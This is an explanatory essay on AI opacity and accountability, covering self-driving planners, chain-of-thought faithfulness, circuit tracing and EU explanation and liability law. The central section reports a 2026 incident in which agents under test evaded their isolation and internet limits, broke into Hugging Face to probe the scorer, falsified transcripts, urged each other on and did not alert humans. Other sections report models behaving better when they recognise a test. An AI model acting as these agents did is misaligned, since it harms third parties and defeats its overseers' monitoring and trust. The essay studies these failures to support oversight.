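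"Responsibility" in these papers is a measure of causal influence, so a traffic cone could have a responsibility of 1. The scores don't show whether a competent driver would have avoided the obstacles, or whether the manufacturer should have trained the network on scenes like this one. Yaacov and colleagues point out that a crash can have several minimal explanations, each sufficient on its own. A court would want all of them, because a manufacturer that ran the analysis itself could publish only the one that made the road look most unusual.

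### Whether the driver becomes responsible

Researchers at the University of York expect autonomous systems to account for their actions by explaining them. CW-Net can supply part of the explanation, but a car can't accept responsibility, so people at the company would still have to answer for its conduct.

A driver who can predict the car better is safer, but this doesn't make the manufacturer answer to anyone. The driver isn't a forum in Bovens's sense, because he can't question the company from behind the wheel or impose consequences on it. The concept readings become useful for accountability when the car stores them and an investigator can get them. They would then restore some of the explanation that is lost with a learned planner. A judge can recognise "The planner treated an empty road as a stopped vehicle" as a bad reason, and nobody could have given that reason from the original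 planner's numbers. This only partly weakens the premise that designers cannot know why a network produced a particular decision because, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, CW-Net can't explain why it considers a scene similar to its training scenes with stopped vehicles.

The same readings could count against the driver. Under Matthias's principle, people are responsible when they have knowledge and control, and a driver who can brake already has some control. If the screen showed 1% for "close to cyclist" and he didn't slow down, the manufacturer could argue that he had been warned, even if the warning was unclear. This would extend the pattern of blaming the nearest human operator. A robotaxi passenger is in a different position because she might see the same reading but have no brake pedal.

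The argument against the driver is weak unless he could have understood the reading and acted on it in time. The safety driver on the test track could have, because he knew what the numbers were for and chose when to switch on self-driving, but someone who bought the car last week probably couldn't. The manufacturer is much more able to notice the problem, since it can compare readings from every car it has tested or sold. If "close to cyclist" stays below 1% whenever there is a cyclist ahead, the company can find out before any single owner does, and a court can ask what the company did about it.

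## Language-model agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Kenny and colleagues had to build named concepts into a planner before anyone could read its reasons, but a language model already produces words. It is a deep neural network that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Many recent models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to software that carries out its commands. If an agent harms someone, investigators can read what it wrote just before it acted, which they can't do with a network that analyzes X-rays.

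### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. Without being told to, some of them got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

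OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

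### What the agents were after

"Motive" here means the purpose stated in an agent's written reasoning for its actions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August summary also describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test.

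The agents had found a way to work out the flags without using the specified flaws, so they needed answers less than one might expect. They had also read a paper about the test, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. So they looked for ways to fool that check, and some hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues. METR's team had AI models sort the stated purposes of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one purpose.

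| Purpose in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to pick one main purpose for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they note that the two purposes were often hard to tell apart. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about emphasis.

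The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. An investigator who knew only how the scorer worked would have found the attack baffling. The agents' written reasoning explains it by showing that they wrongly assumed the other check existed.

Many of the agents also had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

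METR's conclusions are based on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the team found were obvious tests. A bigger weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for three people to read in six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators caught the model making errors and interpreting the agents' behavior too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This is another example of the scalable oversight problem, because the investigators depended on the kind of system they were investigating.

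### Reward hacking and side effects

The attack fits two of the accident problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. The agents' cheating was reward hacking, because the test was meant to measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw but gave the same score for a flag obtained in any other way. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. Since the score depended only on the flag, breaking into another company did not lower an agent's score, just as breaking the vase did not reduce the cleaning robot's reward.

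The inspector in the vase example couldn't tell whether the robot had detected the vase, but in this case many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If such passages give the agents' real reasons, investigators can rule out that the agents failed to recognise Hugging Face as off limits. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and none did so.

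OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Someone who had used only the public product would have had little warning of what the same model might do without those instructions and software.

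### Who answered for it

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its own failures. It had not applied the safeguards of its public products to the test, and the programs that monitor agents' reasoning were not running. In late May one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting internet access they were not allowed to have, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

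OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report. It now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

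This is a good deal of accountability for an opaque system. In Bovens's terms, though, METR was a weak forum. It could question OpenAI's researchers and judge what it found, but it could not impose consequences. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, agreed to seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. Fortune notes that the investigation covered only a few days. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the work. Its investigators admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

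METR's seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The company says that attempts at complex cheating increased, and were rewarded, during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that this "may have contributed" to the attack. It also believes that the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation without the access such an investigation would need.

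### How often models mention a hint

Investigators could explain the attack only because the agents had written down reasons. But a model may write down one reason while something else determines its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer.

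1. The model answers a question without a hint and picks, say, B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to C.
3. If it now picks C, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues measured how often models acknowledged using a hint, counting only the answers that the hint had changed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that they found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint, the models came to rely on the hints but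 mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It depended little on model size but also varied with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
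| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who monitors agents for cheating, but the models still failed to acknowledge the grading hint in more than a fifth of the answers it influenced.

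These percentages are uncertain because they depend partly on how the test is run and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. His two scoring methods also gave different results on the same answers. An AI judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a method that began with a search for key phrases gave 82.6%. For the expert hint, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. A model may mention the professor and then write as if it had reached the answer independently, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is faithful.

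Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for key words. On average, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young reads this as suppression. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a patient or a court that sees only the answer will miss most of the information in the chain of thought, so it matters whether the company keeps the chain and has to hand it over.

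Results from other research are also mixed. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) found that faithfulness also depends on where a cue is placed and how it is delivered. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign is that a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

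*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor might look at an X-ray again because a colleague suspected pneumonia, find the infection, and write a report that describes only the infection. Her report is incomplete, but it gives real reasons for her diagnosis. A court might still want to know about the colleague's suspicion, particularly if it was wrong.

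Another kind of test changes the chain of thought instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model wasn't relying on that part of the chain. The answers depended on the chains much more in some tasks than in others.

The Hugging Face agents' reasoning is probably more trustworthy than these rates suggest. A hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without the model writing out any steps, but an agent that works for days has to keep track of its plans somewhere. The agents' messages and actions also matched their stated purposes. Many agents were keen to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their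 chains of thought. Something the agents never mentioned could still have influenced them.

More than 90% of the agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began soon joined it, but a few refused. One wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Almost all of these agents ran on the same weights. Their chains of thought show that some objected and others made excuses and continued, but not why the same network responded differently in different runs.

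### Tracing a circuit

To answer that kind of question, researchers have to look inside the network. The first obstacle is that most individual units respond to several unrelated things. Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that a model represents more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units could represent three concepts as the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first unit is on for two of the concepts, so it has no single meaning. But the pair still identifies the concept, provided that only one is present at a time.

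Researchers can undo some of this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the units' activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. They call these patterns features, and many have a meaning people can recognise, such as musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Features also affect what the model does. When Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

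A list of features doesn't explain an answer, so Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) set out a way to trace how features affect one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Tracing it takes four steps.

1. **Find readable features.** The researchers train a component that imitates the calculations in the model's layers, but does so with features, only a few of which are active at once.
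2. **Build a replacement model.** They put this component in place of the original calculations. The copy is imperfect. For a small research model, the best version chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. So, for the prompt they are studying, the researchers add correction terms that make the results match exactly. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on.
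3. **Draw an attribution graph.** Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from the words, earlier features and corrections. The researchers draw these as arrows, remove the weak ones and group similar features together.
4. **Intervene.** They return to the original model, suppress or swap some features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later one t is its activity times the weight that connects them:

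Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

In an example with invented numbers, the "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards the answer "Austin", so it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The "capital" feature contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the correction terms add 0.2, for a total of 1.9. "Texas" accounts for about 63% of this total, and the correction terms, which nobody knows how to interpret, account for about 11%.

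The fourth step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original by a different route, as the two insulin-pump networks did. Rudin objects to explaining one model with another for the same reason. In the Dallas case, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the traffic-cone test gave for CW-Net, because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly and kept the question the same.

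### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one question, 36 + 59, the graph showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the sum as about 92 from rough values of the two numbers. The other used only the last digits and what was in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer.

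When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method gives the correct answer, but the graph did not show the model using it. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by whatever means produced correct answers.

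The model in this example explained its answer after giving it, so the example does not discredit chains of thought, which are written before the answer, although it is often taken to. If the model had first written out "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words would have become part of the text from which it computed the answer, and might have affected it. The example more safely supports a lesson for investigators who question a model after an accident. If they asked an agent why it attacked Hugging Face, they would get a plausible story that might not be true, which is a good reason to rely on what the agent wrote at the time.

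The method has serious limits. Anthropic's researchers said that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of the computation, and understanding it took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph also explains only one next token. An investigator could trace just the point at which an agent wrote "We should continue", but any of the millions of tokens in the agent's history might have mattered. Tracing a passage of 1,000 tokens at three hours each would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and at the same success rate most of the graphs would be of little use.

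Anthropic has since made the method easier to use and somewhat broader. In May 2025 it released tools that let outsiders draw such graphs for models with public weights. In July 2025 its researchers published a way to explain attention, which the original method had held fixed rather than explained. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it recognised when it was being tested. When its researchers suppressed those signs, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. This showed that good behaviour in a test may depend partly on the model recognising the test, which its outputs alone might not have revealed, though it didn't fully explain any single decision.

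### Amodei's case for interpretability

Amodei, by then running Anthropic, used the circuit results in his essay to argue that researchers must learn to interpret models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes uses in finance and safety-critical work, because nobody can fully limit what a model might do and a few mistakes could cause great harm. He wanted a tool like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, although Amodei said he would bet strongly on success within five to ten years.

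His best evidence that this might work was an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The teams knew there was a fault to find, which made the exercise easier than checking a model that may have none.

The essay gives opacity much more attention than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had a single line on transparency. By 2025 Amodei regarded many of the risks of AI as "ultimately consequences of this opacity". The change makes sense given the development of language models in between. The designers of a cleaning robot can look for a mistake in the objective they wrote, but nobody writes down most of what a language model learns. Amodei, borrowing from Olah, describes such models as grown more than built.

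Even so, the essay stops short of the argument from opacity. Amodei wants to predict and limit errors, whereas the argument is about who can answer for them. He doesn't propose keeping opaque models off the market, and he opposed requiring companies to scan their models while the methods were so immature. He preferred a rule that they disclose their safety practices. (He also has an interest here, as he says openly: Anthropic hoped to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions.)

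His claim that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical settings was too broad even in 2025, when the FDA had already authorised many medical devices that use AI. It also assumes that people know in advance which settings are safety-critical. OpenAI treated ExploitGym as a research test with lighter safeguards than its products, and launched tens of thousands of agents in it. The test became safety-critical, meaning it could cause serious damage, once the agents could reach other companies' computers. Excluding opaque models from hospitals and aircraft would not have prevented that.

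Amodei also wrote that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power, because researchers could not catch them thinking such thoughts. A year later, METR's investigators read agents' plans to deceive a scoring program, but found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. The investigators found these plans in ordinary text, without the scan Amodei had in mind.

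### Doubts about full explanation

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever explain a large model completely. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity than trace its parts. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that does trace the parts, reached a related conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks the tools are worth having as one safeguard among several, but that researchers will probably never be able to use them to show that a model is free of deception, because they could always have missed something. In March 2025, his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful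 requests, and it cut back its work on them.

Amodei could reply that doctors find tumours with scans that don't explain the whole body. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find faults. It is weaker if a court needs to know that nothing outside the explanation influenced a decision, because the correction terms in an attribution graph represent influences that the graph doesn't explain.

Others think developers can do without a full explanation. Young, crediting Baker and colleagues, distinguishes a chain of thought that mirrors the model's computation exactly from one that merely gives useful warning of dangerous behaviour. Monitoring requires only the second. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after refining its monitoring methods in hindsight, so the next incident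 may be harder to catch. Training could also make the warnings disappear, because a model may learn to cheat without writing about it if developers penalise it for writing about cheating.

Most of OpenAI's remedies don't depend on reading the model's internals. The company is isolating its tests more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken. Uber similarly made its car safer without learning why the labels kept changing. As Kroll would expect, people at OpenAI can say who ignored the warnings in May and who decided to run the test without monitors.

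The origin of the agents' behaviour is harder to establish, and OpenAI's precautions hindered attempts to explain it. The company had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the attack, so METR's investigators could not run it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not have traced the model's circuits, even with a much better method.

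## European law on explanation and liability

METR's investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. In Europe, some people have a legal right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. A new law on defective products will also let courts order manufacturers to hand over evidence. None of these laws expressly bans the safety-critical use of systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

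### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer identified as CK. An Austrian phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight and claimed anything more was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

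Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, because the preamble mentions one but the articles on automated decisions do not. The Court held that people do have "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. People also have a right to contest automated decisions, which CK could not do without knowing the reasons for the decision.

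The Court added that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. Read strictly, this comes close to the argument from opacity. If nobody at the company knows what principles its network applied, the company can't comply, so it shouldn't let the network decide alone. But the Court also suggested that in a case like CK's, a company might comply just by telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

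Suppose a phone company refuses anyone who scores below 50, and a customer scores 46. The credit agency reruns its program, changing one entry at a time. At her previous address she would have scored 53, and if she were ten years older she would have scored 47. She now knows that she would have got the contract if she hadn't moved house.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which an agency can produce for a black box just by running the network again. But it provides less than the argument from opacity requires. The same counterfactual would be true of both insulin-pump networks, although they work differently inside. The customer also hasn't learned why her address should matter to a lender, though she can now object that it shouldn't.

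The explanation must also be faithful, describing what the company "actually applied". If CK's real assessment differed from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. Checking such an explanation is harder. A court-appointed expert thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor and a year of other people's scores to compare with her own, but the Court did not go that far. A company that cites trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally justify refusing such requests.

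### When a doctor makes the final decision

A patient may find the GDPR right harder to use, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a network marks her scan as clear and no doctor looks at it, she can argue that the decision was solely automated, but a radiologist usually reads the scan as well.

An earlier case, the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, may help the patient. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The patient could argue that the network's answer is also an automated decision if the radiologist nearly always accepts it, and she could cite the Jabbour trial, in which many clinicians followed a biased model. The hospital would reply that SCHUFA concerned contracts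 and that its radiologist was free to disagree with the network. It is unclear who would win.

### The AI Act's duties

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which come from two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running an electricity grid. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product those laws cover.

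The European Commission's *Article 13* requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" could mean knowing why the system gave a score, or only knowing what the score indicates. In the weaker sense, a hospital can interpret a score of 0.8 if it knows that 80% of patients with that score turned out to have a tumour, even if nobody knows why a particular patient scored 0.8. The rest of the article fits this weaker reading better. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it, but they have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". A supplier selling a hospital the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested would have to warn it about the network's results elsewhere, but probably wouldn't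 have to give the reasons for one patient's score.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may be relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. These are sensible aims, but the Tempe crash showed how easily such oversight fails. As well as providing a stop button, a supplier would need evidence that its users can oversee the system in practice.

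Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an individual who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that it applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

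But Article 86 leaves out most safety-critical systems. It covers only the uses in Annex III, and excludes critical infrastructure even though Annex III lists it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the excluded systems as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Medical devices and cars fall outside Article 86 because they come under Annex I. Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a hospital that used a system like the pneumonia model this way might owe its patients an explanation.

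The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that suppliers needed were late. The new dates are in the amended version of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu.

| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and most other Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 | Covered |
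| Safety components of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 | Excluded |
| High-risk medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Not covered |
| Cars and aircraft | Do not apply directly | Not covered |

The AI Act lists cars and aircraft in Section B of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to that section, and these do not include Articles 13, 14 and 86. Any duty to explain a collision-avoidance network will therefore come from aviation rules such as those EASA is preparing. The 2024 Act put medical devices in Section A, where Articles 13 and 14 apply. But the duties for medical devices may still change, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit such duties on the grounds that product law already gives equal or better protection.

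Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and so falls outside Article 86.

For now, European law gives a person refused a €10 phone contract a clearer right to an explanation than it gives a person injured by a self-driving car. The argument from opacity would suggest the reverse, since it is strongest where people can die.

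### Software as a defective product

An injured person can instead seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It replaces a 1985 law that made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its preamble says courts should treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

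Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old law covered those from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

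A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. The preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, adds that people can expect particularly high safety from products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every possible failure in the instructions, and it must allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, as far as compensation is concerned, because an injured person need not show that any designer could have predicted the output.

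The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier through disclosure of evidence and through presumptions.

If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, and the manufacturer may have to compile new documents to comply. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them.

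A presumption lets the court treat something as true unless the manufacturer disproves it. Under the European Union's directive, a court presumes that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm.

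Another presumption matters more for opaque systems. It applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and can show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume the defect, the link or both. The text from the Council of the European Union mentions machine learning as a source of complexity. One of its examples is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant does not have to explain what makes the system hard to understand.

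### A claim for a missed tumour

Suppose that in January 2027 a company starts selling a network that reads chest scans, advertising that it finds 95% of tumours above a certain size. In March a hospital scans a patient, the network marks her scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. Ten months later doctors find a tumour that has spread, and she sues the manufacturer.

| What she has to establish | Would she normally need to explain the network? | What she can use instead |
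|---|---|---|
| She suffered harm | No | Medical evidence |
| The network was defective | Possibly | Test results or a presumption |
| The defect made the network miss her tumour | Yes | A presumption, if the link is likely |
| Missing the tumour made her illness worse | No | Medical evidence about earlier treatment |

She begins with two radiologists who say the tumour was visible on the March scan. This should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer's test records show the following results for tumours of her size.

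| Scanner | Tumours tested | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 900 | 882 (98%) | 18 (2%) |
| Newer model | 100 | 68 (68%) | 32 (32%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 50 (5%) |

The advertised figure was correct, but her hospital uses the newer scanner. A single missed tumour would not prove a defect, because even good networks and good radiologists miss some. It probably would not count as an obvious malfunction either; the preamble's example of one is an exploding glass bottle. But she can argue that the public has a right to expect far better than 68% from a product sold as finding 95% of tumours, and judging that argument does not require interpreting the network's weights.

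If the manufacturer had refused to hand over the records, the court would have presumed the defect. If it had broken the medical-device rules on testing, she might have relied on that breach. For devices sold after August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act would require the instructions to mention a known drop in accuracy on one type of scanner, so an omission could help a claimant in the same way. This assumes that the article still applies in full to medical devices by then. An earlier patient's successful claim would also help. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective, and every copy of a fixed network has the same weights.

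Showing that the scanner problem caused this particular miss is harder, because the network might have missed her tumour on any scanner. To prove otherwise directly, she would have to know why the network gave her scan a low score, and nobody can tell her that. But the test results provide an estimate. The network misses 2% of tumours on the older scanner and 32% on the newer one, so about 30 of every 32 misses on the newer scanner, or 94%, would not have happened at the older scanner's rate. If the tumours in the two groups were equally hard to see, the scanner problem is a likely cause of her miss, and the court can presume that it was the cause.

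Doctors can give evidence about whether earlier treatment would have helped, as they would if a radiologist working without the network had missed the tumour. The court would also have to consider whether the hospital would have acted on a warning from the network.

The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, and an explanation would help. For example, the manufacturer could alter the March scan to resemble one from the older scanner and run the network again. If the network still marked the scan as clear, the scanner was probably not to blame. A manufacturer that can't produce such evidence is likely to lose. The directive therefore places much of the cost of opacity on the company that chose to sell an opaque product, which gives the company a financial reason to make its networks easier to examine.

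The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. This defence would fail here, because the company's own tests revealed the problem and Zech and colleagues had published their tests in 2018. It might succeed for a fault that no known test could find. Member states may keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product, so the outcome could differ between countries.

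Under the directive, the manufacturer could not pay less by showing that someone else, such as the radiologist, also made a mistake. In Benavides v. Tesla, by contrast, a Florida jury assigned only a third of the responsibility to Tesla. In the radiology case, the manufacturer might later recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient would not have to wait for that dispute to end.

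### Claims that the directive does not cover

The patient might prefer to sue the hospital for relying too heavily on the network. The directive would not help her, because it concerns manufacturers and others in the supply chain. She would normally have to prove under national law that the hospital was careless.

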